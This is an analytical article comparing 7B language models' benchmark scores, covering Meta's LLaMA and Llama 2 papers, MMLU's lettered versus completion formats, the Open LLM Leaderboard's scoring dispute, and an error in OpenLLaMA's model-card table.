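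CommonsenseQA also widens Llama 2 7B's lead over MPT-7B and Falcon 7B, which score 21.3 and 20.8 on it. Guessing among its five options would give 20. In the summary table, Llama 2 7B leads MPT-7B by 6.5 points and Falcon 7B by nearly 8. Without CommonsenseQA, its leads on the other seven tests are 2.2 and about 3.5 points.

If BoolQ replaces CommonsenseQA, as in the first LLaMA paper, LLaMA 7B averages 66.1 and Llama 2 7B averages 66.3, a gain of 0.2 points instead of 3.1. Comparing the average of the eight scores in the first paper with the 63.9 in the second would make the newer model look two points worse.

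The reading-comprehension column has a milder form of the same problem. It averages SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ, and rises from 58.5 to 61.3. SQuAD accounts for 7.2 points of the three scores' combined 8.6-point increase.

Llama 2 7B's figure in the mathematics column appears to be a mistake. Meta defines the column as the average of GSM8K and MATH, and LLaMA 7B's entry of 6.95 is indeed the average of 11.0 and 2.9. Llama 2 7B's entry of 14.6 is its GSM8K score alone, and the average would be 8.55. The table therefore shows the mathematics score more than doubling between the two models, when by Meta's definition it rose by 1.6 points. The 13B model's entry has the same error, which puts it at 28.7, above the 34B model's 24.2. Meta repeats both entries in the model card for Llama 2 7B.

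### Two tests that Meta doubted

For the first LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues tracked several benchmark scores during training. Most rose steadily as the model's predictions of its training text improved, but SIQA and WinoGrande were exceptions. SIQA scores varied a great deal during training, which, they wrote, "may indicate that this benchmark is not reliable". On WinoGrande, the 33B and 65B models had similar scores throughout training.

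The final scores give some support to the doubt about SIQA. The Llama 2 paper lists SIQA scores for twelve models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them lie between 47.2 and 52.3. Llama 2 70B scores only 2.4 points higher than Llama 2 7B on SIQA, compared with 8 points higher on HellaSwag. SIQA hardly separates models of such different sizes, so it is of little use for comparing two models of the same size.

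Meta nevertheless kept both tests in the Llama 2 commonsense average. They make little difference here. Without SIQA, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA, the average of the remaining five tests rises from 66.7 for LLaMA 7B to 67.1 for Llama 2 7B. That improvement is slightly larger than on seven tests, but still under half a point.

### Different scores for the same model

Meta's own publications do not always agree on what a model scored. In the first LLaMA paper, LLaMA 7B has a zero-shot TriviaQA score of 50.0. In the Llama 2 paper the same model has 63.3. The papers also differ with solved examples in the prompt:

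| Solved examples | LLaMA 7B, first paper | LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 paper | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| 1 | 53.4 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 72.1 |
| 64 | 57.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 |

The first paper used the development set of a filtered version of TriviaQA, and the second used the part of the validation data based on Wikipedia articles. The different questions very likely explain the difference in scores. All four sizes of LLaMA score between 12.8 and 14.1 points higher in the second paper, whatever the number of examples, while their scores on NaturalQuestions, the other test in the same group, are almost all identical in the two papers. The Wikipedia questions may be easier for these models because LLaMA's training text included Wikipedia about twice, but Meta gives no explanation.

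Llama 2 7B scores 2.5 points higher than LLaMA 7B on zero-shot TriviaQA when both models answer the same questions. Comparing the old model's score from the first paper with the new model's score from the second would give a gain of 15.8 points. According to the first paper, the published TriviaQA scores of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM come from a third set of questions, and its TriviaQA comparison leaves those models out.

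GSM8K scores are also easy to compare wrongly. The first paper gives LLaMA 7B's score as 11.0 with one answer per problem, and as 18.1 when the model writes 100 solutions and the most frequent answer counts. The Llama 2 paper reports only single-answer scores, so Llama 2 7B's 14.6 is an improvement on 11.0. Comparing it with 18.1 would make it look like a decline.

Meta gave two different ARC-Easy scores for LLaMA 7B without labelling them differently. The first paper reports 72.8, but a copy of Meta's original model card, Hugging Face's *llama 7b hf*, lists 76.7. The seven other commonsense scores that appear in both documents are the same. Llama 2 7B scores 75.2 on ARC-Easy, so it either gained 2.4 points or lost 1.5, depending on which figure is right. With the card's figure, LLaMA 7B averages 65.2 over the seven tests other than CommonsenseQA, slightly above Llama 2 7B's 64.7.

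In April 2024 Meta published new scores for Llama 2 7B in the model card for Llama 3. Several hardly changed. MMLU went from 45.3 to 45.7, CommonsenseQA went from 57.8 to 57.6, and TriviaQA stayed at 72.1. But BoolQ fell from 77.4 to 65.5, although both documents describe the test as zero-shot. The 13B and 70B models also fell on BoolQ, by 15 and 12 points. Since all three sizes are affected, Meta probably changed the prompt or how it scored the answers. The 7B model's 11.9-point drop is more than ten times as large as the 0.9-point gain from LLaMA 7B to Llama 2 7B on this test.

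The same card lists 73.3 for Llama 2 7B on WinoGrande with five solved examples, while the paper reports 69.2 with none. On BIG-Bench Hard, the card lists 38.1 and the paper 32.6. Both of those runs used three examples, but in the card's newer run the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The score differences between protocols are also larger than the gaps between the two models.

### Scores for other developers' models

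Meta got other models' scores in different ways for the two papers. For the commonsense comparison in the first, it copied them from those models' own papers. LLaMA 7B scored close to GPT-3, which has 26 times as many parameters. GPT-3 is ahead on five of the seven tests for which both have a score, but by only 0.1 points on WinoGrande and 0.4 on OpenBookQA. Leads that small mean little when OpenAI tested GPT-3 and Meta tested LLaMA. Meta did, however, use GPT-3's rule for ranking answers on OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

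PaLM 8B was the competing model closest in size to LLaMA 7B. Its code results were published in charts, so Meta read the values off them. LLaMA 7B scored 10.5 on HumanEval and PaLM 8B about 3.6, a gap unlikely to be due to misreading a chart. LLaMA 7B also scored higher on GSM8K (11.0 to 4.1) and MMLU (35.1 to 25.4).

For the second paper, Meta ran MPT and Falcon itself, then reported the higher of its own score and any published score for each test. This rule favours MPT and Falcon, because Llama 2's scores come only from Meta's own runs. Llama 2 7B still leads both models in every column of the summary table except code, where MPT-7B scores 20.5 and Llama 2 7B scores 16.8. The rule makes Llama 2's leads more convincing, but MPT-7B's lead on code might have been smaller if Meta had used only its own results.

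Taking the higher score can also mix results from different test protocols, and Meta seems not to have applied its phrase "any publicly reported results" literally. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives Falcon 7B three MMLU scores, 25.4, 27.8 and 35.0, from three programs that run the test differently. Meta reported 26.2, which is lower than two of them. The post describes LLaMA as the top model on the leaderboard, so it presumably came out before Llama 2. It also thanks three members of the LLaMA team who co-wrote the Llama 2 paper. Meta therefore probably knew of the higher scores and left them out because the scoring methods differed, which would be a sensible decision.

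The rule also doesn't help when Meta's test does not suit a model and nobody has published a better result. Falcon 40B solves 29.8 percent of the MBPP tasks but only 0.6 percent of the HumanEval tasks, and Falcon 7B solves 11.2 percent of MBPP and none of HumanEval. Both tests require short Python programs, and no other family in the table has such a gap. The low HumanEval scores seem more likely to come from a problem with the prompt, or with how Meta's software extracted the program from the model's output, than from an almost complete inability to solve the tasks.

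### What changed between the two models

Llama 2 7B differs from LLaMA 7B in its number of training tokens, data mixture and context length. Both models used the same peak learning rate and a batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates) of 4 million tokens. Meta added grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model is in use, only to the 34B and 70B Llama 2 models.

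Among the changes to the 7B model, the context length is the only one for which the Llama 2 paper reports a separate experiment. Touvron and colleagues trained two models on 150 billion tokens each, one with a context of about 2,000 tokens and the other with about 4,000, and kept everything else the same. The longer context helped a great deal on tests with long documents. On ordinary benchmarks the effect was small and went in both directions:

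| Context length | HellaSwag | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 75.1 | 25.5 | 53.7 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.8 | 25.5 | 52.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The longer context therefore probably doesn't explain most of Llama 2 7B's gains, although these training runs were short. QuAC may be an exception, because its prompts contain both a passage and a conversation. Adding one solved example lowers the QuAC score of all four LLaMA models (from 38.9 to 32.0 for LLaMA 7B) but raises the score of all four Llama 2 models, though only from 39.4 to 39.7 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's longer context could explain this difference, since the added example may not have fit in the LLaMA models' context.

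A gain on MMLU or GSM8K could come from the extra tokens, the new data or both, since Meta changed them at the same time. It could also come from chance in training. According to the model card copied on Hugging Face, Meta trained only one LLaMA model of each size, so it could not measure how much the scores would vary between runs.

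## Why do 7B models differ so much on MMLU?

The Llama 2 paper reports nearly equal HellaSwag scores for four 7B models, from 74.1 to 77.2 percent. Their MMLU scores differ much more, with Falcon 7B at 26.2 percent, MPT-7B at 26.8, LLaMA 7B at 35.1 and Llama 2 7B at 45.3. Models this close on everyday descriptions are unlikely to differ so much in their knowledge of academic subjects. Most of the spread probably comes from MMLU's lettered format, since only some of these models can answer with a letter.

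### The leaderboard dispute of 2023

The issue came up because of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Hugging Face set it up after its staff found published scores almost impossible to reproduce, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard ran every model through EleutherAI's harness on four tests, including MMLU. Users noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper.

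Hugging Face looked into these differences with help from the LLaMA and Falcon teams, and found three programs that produced an "MMLU score". The Berkeley researchers who made the test had published their own code, which Meta had adapted. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness each had their own version.

The original code, HELM and the harness use nearly the same prompt. Each gives five solved examples, then the question, the four lettered options, and "Answer:". The original code and HELM start with a line that names the subject, such as US foreign policy, while the harness leaves it out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also puts "Choices:" before the options.

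The programs differ more in what they do with the model's probabilities:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, which must be the correct letter.
- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compares the probabilities of four longer strings, each made of a letter and the full text of its option.

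In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters. The original MMLU code counts this as correct, and HELM counts it as wrong.

Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models:

| Model | Original | HELM | Older harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
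| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original MMLU code reproduces Meta's published score for LLaMA 7B exactly and comes within 0.2 points for LLaMA 65B, so Meta's numbers were sound. Compared with the original code, the older harness gives LLaMA 65B a score about 15 points lower and Falcon 7B a score almost 10 points higher. It also changes the order of the models. LLaMA 7B leads Falcon 7B by 9.7 points with the original code and by 6.1 with HELM, but trails it by 0.8 with the older harness. Falcon 40B is well behind LLaMA 65B with the original code but 4 points ahead with the older harness.

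HELM and the original code mostly agree, because five examples are usually enough to make a letter the most probable next token. With identical prompts, HELM could never give a higher score than the original code, since a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But Falcon 7B scores 2.4 points higher with HELM, so the wording of the prompt or some other detail must also affect the scores.

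The harness's rule is a hybrid of the lettered and completion formats. The model sees the options and their letters, but each option's score is the probability of its letter multiplied by the probability of its text. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5 and a wrong letter 0.3, then gives the correct option's text 0.4 and the wrong option's text 0.8. The products are 0.20 and 0.24, so the wrong option scores higher although the model prefers the correct letter. In principle this should seldom happen with a strong model because, as Gu and colleagues point out, once the options are in the prompt, a few tokens are enough to identify one of them, and the rest of its text is then nearly certain. The large drops in the bigger LLaMA models' scores suggest that the text still mattered a good deal, though Hugging Face did not test this separately.

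The option's text helps a model that can't choose among letters, because it lets some of the model's knowledge affect the result. This would explain why Falcon 7B, INCITE 7B and GPT-NeoX 20B all gain 7 to 10 points with the harness. Their scores with the other two programs are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The three 7B models score within one point of each other with the harness.

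While Hugging Face was writing up its findings, contributors to the harness changed its MMLU code to match the original, and the company began rerunning the leaderboard's models. Hugging Face notes in its post that a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B, tested with the old code, would have scored about 15 points below Meta's published result.

### MMLU without the letters

The harness gave only a partial view of what the weaker models knew. Gu and colleagues tested the same weights on MMLU in both formats, with five solved examples each time:

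| Model | Lettered | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 29.0 | 40.1 |
| MPT-7B | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 51.1 |

The lettered scores span 39 points and the completion scores span 11. Falcon 7B is last in the lettered format, 18 points behind Llama 2 7B, but only 2 points behind it in the completion format. Falcon 7B clearly has some of the knowledge that MMLU tests, but its lettered score reflects almost none of it.

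The two versions of OLMo are the most striking pair. Ai2 announced the newer one with a "24 point improvement on MMLU". Gu and colleagues found a gain of 26 points in the lettered format but only 1.9 in the completion format. The newer version is also somewhat better on other tests, but none of those gains is close to 26 points. Its completion average over ten tests is 68.0, compared with 65.3 for the older version.

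The completion score is not a pure measure of knowledge either, because exam questions often depend on their options. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scores 79.8 with letters and 60.7 with completion. The more recent models that Lee and colleagues tested average 63.6 with letters and 40.1 with completion. That completion average is no higher than INCITE 7B's completion score, although the two studies use different examples and correct for answer length differently. The completion format therefore probably understates the progress from OLMo's first version to its second, while the lettered format overstates it.

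### When models start to answer with letters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats throughout training. They trained ten models with Llama 2 7B's architecture on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. At the end of training, the models averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU in the lettered format, about what guessing would give, and 37.5 percent in the completion format.

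The lettered score also failed to show that the models were improving. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily each score rose from checkpoint to checkpoint, on a scale where 1 means it never fell. The result was 0.95 for the completion score and 0.09 for the lettered score. A developer using lettered scores to compare two datasets at this stage would have been comparing noise, so Madaan and colleagues recommend the completion format for such experiments.

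They then trained a 13B model on the same data for longer. At about 800 billion tokens, its lettered score jumped and overtook its completion score. Gu and colleagues saw the same change in the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B, but at about 400 billion tokens. After that, the lettered score kept rising while the completion score levelled off.

This evidently doesn't happen at a fixed number of tokens. INCITE 7B and MPT-7B were each trained on a trillion tokens, more than twice as many as OLMo needed, and still score 29 and 30 with letters, while LLaMA 7B, also trained on a trillion, scores 35. Model size doesn't determine it either. In an experiment for the Llama 2 paper, Meta trained three variants of a 30B model on 150 billion tokens. The variants scored about 75 on HellaSwag, as high as a finished 7B model, but only 26.5 to 28.0 on MMLU.

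Much smaller models can have the skill. In Gu and colleagues' extended results, Qwen2 0.5B, a 2024 model with a fourteenth of the parameters of a 7B model, scores 45.3 on MMLU with letters. That is 10 points more than Meta reported for LLaMA 7B and almost level with Llama 2 7B. On HellaSwag, however, it scores 48.9, while Llama 2 7B scores 78.9. Qwen2 0.5B is unlikely to contain as much knowledge as Llama 2 7B, so the contents of its training data more likely explain its MMLU score.

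The two formats agree less well among models of one size than across models of many sizes. Falcon 7B, for example, is last of the eight models above with letters and fifth with completion. Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the formats across 70 models, but those models range from half a billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones in any format.

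### Matching an answer to its letter

One explanation for the sudden jump is that answering with a letter takes an extra step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a 2026 paper, describes two stages in which the model first selects an answer and then connects it to a symbol, a step researchers call binding. The letter for an answer changes from question to question, so the model can't store the connection in its weights and has to work it out from the prompt each time.

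*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how models turn an answer into its letter. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) found attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, that draw on the correct letter in the list when the model is about to answer. These heads seem to represent a letter by its place in the list, such as first or third. A model without such a mechanism could identify the correct answer but have no way to convert it into a letter.

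*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3B model tuned to follow instructions. Early versions often answered multiple-choice questions with a paragraph that contained the correct answer, even when the prompt asked for one letter. The developers added artificial training examples that list several lettered statements and ask for the letter of a particular one. Because the answer is already in the prompt, these examples can teach the model to bind letters to statements without teaching it any facts. The case is weaker evidence about base models, because this model was tuned for conversation and the problem may have been partly a failure to follow instructions.

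Lee and colleagues object that binding can't be the whole explanation, because even models that bind well do worse with lettered answers on tests like HellaSwag. This limits what binding can explain about strong models on those tests, but it doesn't affect the case of Falcon 7B, whose scores with lettered answers are near chance on every kind of test.

A rival explanation is that some models have had more practice with multiple-choice questions. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites an experiment by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which adding such questions to a model's training raised its MMLU score considerably but did not improve its results on tasks in other formats. If this explanation is right, the jump comes when a model has seen enough exam questions, and its timing depends on how many of them the training data contains. This fits the differences between models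 with equal token budgets better than the amount of training alone does. The same paper found that the MMLU scores of the Yi and Qwen models changed by nearly 20 points on average between the usual format and completion. It treats such sensitivity as a possible sign of overfitting to the usual format, and therefore used completion for its main results.

The two explanations are compatible, since practice with exam questions may be how a model learns to bind. If binding is a general skill, a model that has it can use its knowledge in any lettered test, but some of the gain from practising on questions very similar to those in the test may not carry over to anything else. The newer OLMo's results give some reason to suspect this narrower kind of gain. It scores 85.8 on CommonsenseQA with letters, above Llama 3 70B's 83.2, but 70.4 with completion, slightly below its predecessor's 70.8.

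Seeing the options can also help a model in ways that have little to do with knowledge. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) discusses evidence that models use the options as hints, for instance by working backwards from them. This probably matters less for the 7B scores of 2023 than for recent reasoning models, because a base model that must answer with a single token cannot write out such reasoning.

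### Llama 2 7B's two largest gains

Llama 2 7B's largest gains over LLaMA 7B were 24 points on CommonsenseQA and 10 on MMLU. The MMLU scores are certainly lettered, because Meta used the original code's method. For CommonsenseQA, Touvron and colleagues give the number of solved examples, seven, but not the format. It can be inferred by comparing their scores with those that Gu and colleagues measured in each format with five examples:

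| Model | Meta | Lettered | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 21.3 | 20.9 | 70.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.8 | 20.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 74.2 |

Meta's scores are within 1.5 points of those from the lettered format and at least 16 points below those from the completion format, so Meta almost certainly used letters. MPT-7B and Falcon 7B score no better than chance (20 percent) in the lettered format but answer more than 70 percent of the same questions correctly in the completion format, where Llama 2 7B's lead over Falcon 7B shrinks from 37 points to 0.8.

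LLaMA 7B seems to have only partly learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. It scored 33.6 on CommonsenseQA and 35.1 on MMLU, above chance on both but far below what a model with its knowledge could presumably reach. If so, Llama 2 7B's gains would come largely from better use of the answer letters.

Gu and colleagues did not test LLaMA 7B, so we can only estimate how much of Llama 2 7B's lead over it comes from being better at answering with letters. INCITE 7B and MPT-7B, the other models trained on a trillion tokens, score about 40 on MMLU and 70 on CommonsenseQA in the completion format. If LLaMA 7B scored about the same, Llama 2 7B would lead it by around 4 points on each test in that format. The remaining 6 points on MMLU and 20 on CommonsenseQA would come mainly from answering with letters. This estimate is rough because a point in one format is not exactly equivalent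 to a point in the other, and LLaMA 7B may well have been better than INCITE 7B and MPT-7B.

Llama 2 7B's MMLU score is poor evidence that it learned much more about law or medicine from Meta's second dataset than LLaMA 7B learned from the first.

### The second leaderboard and its end

Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard with a new version in June 2024, after testing more than 7,000 models. Its reasons were that the old tests had become too easy, some newer models had probably trained on test questions, and some of the tests contained errors. MMLU had all three problems. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two attempts to fix MMLU and notes that neither checks whether the questions appear in models' training data. MMLU-Redux corrects ambiguous questions, questions with several right answers, and wrong answer keys. MMLU-Pro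 has harder, expert-reviewed questions with ten options instead of four.

The new leaderboard used MMLU-Pro. It also rescaled every score so that guessing counts as zero:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing level) / (100 − guessing level)

Rescaling the MMLU scores in the Llama 2 paper so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100 gives 1.6 for Falcon 7B, 2.4 for MPT-7B, 13.5 for LLaMA 7B and 27.1 for Llama 2 7B. The rescaled scores make it much clearer that the first two models barely beat chance. They don't show whether a model near zero lacks the knowledge or only the ability to answer with letters.

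The first leaderboard used one fixed version of the harness, so its scores no longer matched those from newer versions. For the second leaderboard, Hugging Face and EleutherAI checked the code for each test by hand, but they missed some errors. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had marked correct math answers wrong because of their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places in the ranking.

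A month later burtenshaw, who posts for Hugging Face, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists it as an archived project that tested over 11,000 models.

### MMLU as a test of current models

By 2024, most new models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could answer with letters, and their scores had moved closer together. In Gu and colleagues' extended results, Mistral 7B v0.3 scores 63.5, DCLM 7B 64.4, Llama 3.1 8B 66.9, Gemma 2 9B 70.6 and Qwen2 7B 71.8. These scores span about 8 points, compared with 19 for the four models in the Llama 2 paper. Chen, one of the developers of MMLU-Pro, describes the same clustering on MMLU in slides covering a larger group of models, and reports that MMLU-Pro separates them better.

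In 2026, MMLU still easily separates a current 8B model from Llama 2 7B. It is probably a weak test for ranking the best current models of this size, because a gap of 2 or 3 points could come from faulty questions or training on the format. For models trained on one or two trillion tokens, such as the open reproductions, MMLU remains informative if the tester runs both the lettered and completion formats. A lettered score near 25 then shows that the model can't yet use the letters, and the completion score is a better measure of its knowledge.

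## Does OpenLLaMA 7B match LLaMA 7B?

OpenLLaMA 7B v1 scores close to LLaMA 7B on most of the tests its developers ran. In their most widely copied table, OpenLLaMA's average is about two points higher, mostly because one row of numbers is wrong. With that row corrected, the averages are nearly equal, and LLaMA has a slight edge on the individual tests. None of these tests covers code, mathematics or recalling facts without answer options.

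### Was the data the only difference?

Geng and Liu trained OpenLLaMA 7B v1 with LLaMA's settings and on the same number of tokens, one trillion. They call the dataset "the only difference" from LLaMA's setup in the project's README, but the new tokenizer matters as well.

OpenLLaMA 7B v1 doesn't match LLaMA 7B on code, however good its training data is, because its tokenizer merges consecutive spaces. This changes little in ordinary prose, but in Python the number of spaces at the start of a line shows which loop or function the line belongs to. After merging, a line indented by four spaces and a line indented by eight both start with one space. The model could not learn Python's indentation from such text and cannot write it. Geng and Liu warn that v1 will not work on tests such as HumanEval, where LLaMA 7B scores 10.5 percent.

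The different tokenizers also mean that equal token budgets don't cover exactly the same amount of text, though the difference is probably small for English prose. It is also unclear how often OpenLLaMA processed each document. RedPajama has more than 1.2 trillion tokens, so a run of one trillion could not cover all of it even once, whereas Meta trained LLaMA on Wikipedia about twice over. Geng and Liu do not list each source's share of their run, so OpenLLaMA may have trained on much less encyclopedia text than LLaMA did, even where the two datasets contain the same articles.

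Geng and Liu also wrote their own training software, EasyLM, and ran it on Google's TPU chips. They report processing over 2,200 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens takes about 126,000 chip-hours. If the two models score differently, the dataset is the most likely cause, but the tokenizer and the training software also differ.

### Three problems with the tokenizer

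The first public versions lost line breaks, which was a more serious fault than merging spaces. Line breaks separate paragraphs, list items and lines of code, and few-shot prompts depend on them because each solved example usually starts on a new line. The faulty run had reached 300 billion tokens when The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) reported on it in early May. Geng and Liu retrained the tokenizer and started again, discarding at least that much training, almost a third of the final budget. Scores for the early previews are therefore for a different model from the one they released in June.

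Geng and Liu noted that the training loss was lower with the new tokenizer. The loss is the model's average error in predicting each next token, so a lower loss normally indicates a better model. But changing the tokenizer also changes which tokens are averaged. If the text now contains many easily predicted line breaks, the loss can fall without the model getting better at anything else. The fix was clearly right, but the lower loss is weak evidence of how much it helped.

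OpenLLaMA v1 still merged spaces, and a third problem affected people who downloaded the finished model. Hugging Face's transformers library, which is commonly used to load language models, can automatically convert a tokenizer into a faster version, but the converted OpenLLaMA tokenizer sometimes split text into the wrong tokens. Geng and Liu advised users to turn off this conversion and to change a line in EleutherAI's harness before testing the model. On the v1 model card, they also recommended starting prompts with the special token that marked the start of a text in training.

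An outsider who ran the harness with its usual settings could thus have fed OpenLLaMA the wrong tokens, or left out the starting token, and got a score that was too low. Any v1 score from a leaderboard that ran hundreds of models the same way may be too low for the same reason.

### The developers' comparison

Geng and Liu ran both models through the same harness, which removes most of the protocol differences that make Meta's published scores hard to use in this comparison. They do not state how many solved examples the prompts contained or which version of the harness they used.

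Five of the tests in their comparison are outside the usual set for 7B models. The task in ANLI and RTE is to determine whether a statement follows from a text. Hired annotators wrote ANLI's questions to fool language models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. The task in WiC is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In ReCoRD, it is to fill in the name missing from a sentence about a news article. TruthfulQA has questions that invite a popular but false answer.

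The harness reports two scores for seven of the tests. For five of these, the scores come from the raw log-probability rule and from length normalization. The harness labels the raw score "acc", as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. ReCoRD's two scores are for exact matches and for partly matching words. TruthfulQA's first score counts how often the model prefers the one correct answer, and its second is the share of probability that the model gives to all true answers. The corrected results, in percent, are:

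| Test | LLaMA 7B, first score | OpenLLaMA 7B v1, first score | LLaMA 7B, second score | OpenLLaMA 7B v1, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 35 | 33 | – | – |
| ANLI, round 2 | 34 | 36 | – | – |
| ANLI, round 3 | 37 | 38 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 39 | 37 | 41 | 38 |
| ARC-Easy | 68 | 72 | 52 | 68 |
| BoolQ | 75 | 71 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 56 | 53 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenBookQA | 29 | 30 | 41 | 40 |
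| PIQA | 78 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| ReCoRD | 91 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| RTE | 56 | 60 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | 21 | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| WiC | 50 | 51 | – | – |
| WinoGrande | 68 | 67 | – | – |

Only one of the 21 pairs of scores, the normalized scores on ARC-Easy, differs by more than 4 points. Geng and Liu left out two tests, CB and WSC, because their model did suspiciously well on them.

### The error in the model card

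The OpenLLaMA 7B model card from openlm-research contains an earlier version of this table, with an average of 0.53 for LLaMA and 0.55 for OpenLLaMA. The project's README gives 0.55 for both. For these two models the tables are identical except in two rows:

| Row | LLaMA 7B, model card | OpenLLaMA 7B, model card | LLaMA 7B, README | OpenLLaMA 7B, README |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 56 | 53 | 75 | 71 |
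| HellaSwag, raw | 36 | 63 | 56 | 53 |

The card's BoolQ row, mislabeled "ddboolq", contains the raw HellaSwag scores, and the true BoolQ scores are missing. The numbers in the card's HellaSwag row match nothing in the README, and their origin is unknown. They are also implausible, because they would put OpenLLaMA 7B 27 points ahead of LLaMA on raw HellaSwag, although it is a point behind on the normalized score for the same questions. The same two rows are wrong for OpenLLaMA 3B and for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters that Geng and Liu included for comparison. The column for an unfinished 13B model looks right, so the mistake probably happened when someone assembled the table from separate results.

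In effect, the card replaces a test on which OpenLLaMA trails by 4 points with one on which it leads by 27. Averaged over 21 rows, this 31-point swing widens OpenLLaMA's lead by 1.5 points. The lead is 1.9 points in the card and 0.4 in the README, recalculated from the rounded entries.

The faulty table also appears on the openlm-research card for the 3B model, and at least one third-party copy of that card repeats the table's averages. The openlm-research card for the later 7B v2 has the corrected table. Readers can therefore find both versions under the developers' own name, but the corrected version is the one to use.

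### What the average counts

Even the corrected average is an odd measure, because its 21 rows come from only 12 tests. The seven tests with two scores count twice and ANLI counts three times, while BoolQ, RTE, WiC and WinoGrande count once. A model that does well on ARC-Easy therefore gets twice as much credit as one that does equally well on BoolQ. Using one score from each row of the results table gives a fairer average:

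| Average | LLaMA 7B | OpenLLaMA 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 scores, model card | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| All 21 scores, README | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| First scores only | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Second scores where available | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| Second scores where available, without ARC-Easy | 54.8 | 54.5 |

With the first scores, the models are within 0.1 points of each other, and the rounded entries don't allow a much finer comparison. Counting ANLI as one test instead of three makes little difference. With the second scores, OpenLLaMA leads by 0.8 points, but LLaMA is slightly ahead if ARC-Easy is excluded.

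### LLaMA's low score on ARC-Easy

Length normalization lowers LLaMA 7B's ARC-Easy score from 68 to 52 and LLaMA 13B's from 75 to 59, a loss of 16 points each. The other six models in the README, which include GPT-J and five versions of OpenLLaMA, lose only 3 to 5 points. This difference suggests that something in the harness did not suit Meta's weights or tokenizer.

Other results support this suspicion. Meta, which also normalized by character count on most tests, reported 72.8 for LLaMA 7B on ARC-Easy. *Introducing OpenLM* (2023), by LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models, lists 65. Kandpal and colleagues' paper on openly licensed training data lists 67.9. These evaluators may have used different rules for this test, but all three scores are well above 52.

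A fault in how the harness handled LLaMA's tokens is a possible cause. In Hugging Face's *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the Open LLM Leaderboard's page, users reported a problem with how the harness encoded a question and its answer. One user said that the problem affected only LLaMA models and that later versions of the harness raised their scores by about 5 points on average. However, the discussion is about MMLU, and nobody in it mentions ARC-Easy.

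A fault of this kind could lower a normalized score without changing the raw score. If the harness put the same improbable token before every answer, all the answers would lose about the same log-probability, and the raw rule would still choose the same one. Length normalization would spread that loss over more characters in longer answers, which would shift the model's choice towards them. But ARC-Challenge has similar questions, and LLaMA 7B's score there rises by 2 points with normalization, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

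Whatever the cause, 52 is a poor estimate of what LLaMA 7B can do on ARC-Easy. If normalization had lowered its score by 4 points, as it did OpenLLaMA's, it would have scored 64. The averages of the second scores would then be 55.5 for LLaMA and 55.4 for OpenLLaMA, as close as the averages of the first scores.

### Tests that neither model can do

Another weakness of the near-perfect tie is that on some tests both models score about what guessing would give, so those tests give almost no evidence about which model is better. ANLI has three options, and the models score between 33 and 38 percent. WiC has two, and they score 50 and 51 percent. Their first scores on TruthfulQA are also close to guessing. RTE is borderline, since the models score 56 and 60 percent and guessing would give 50.

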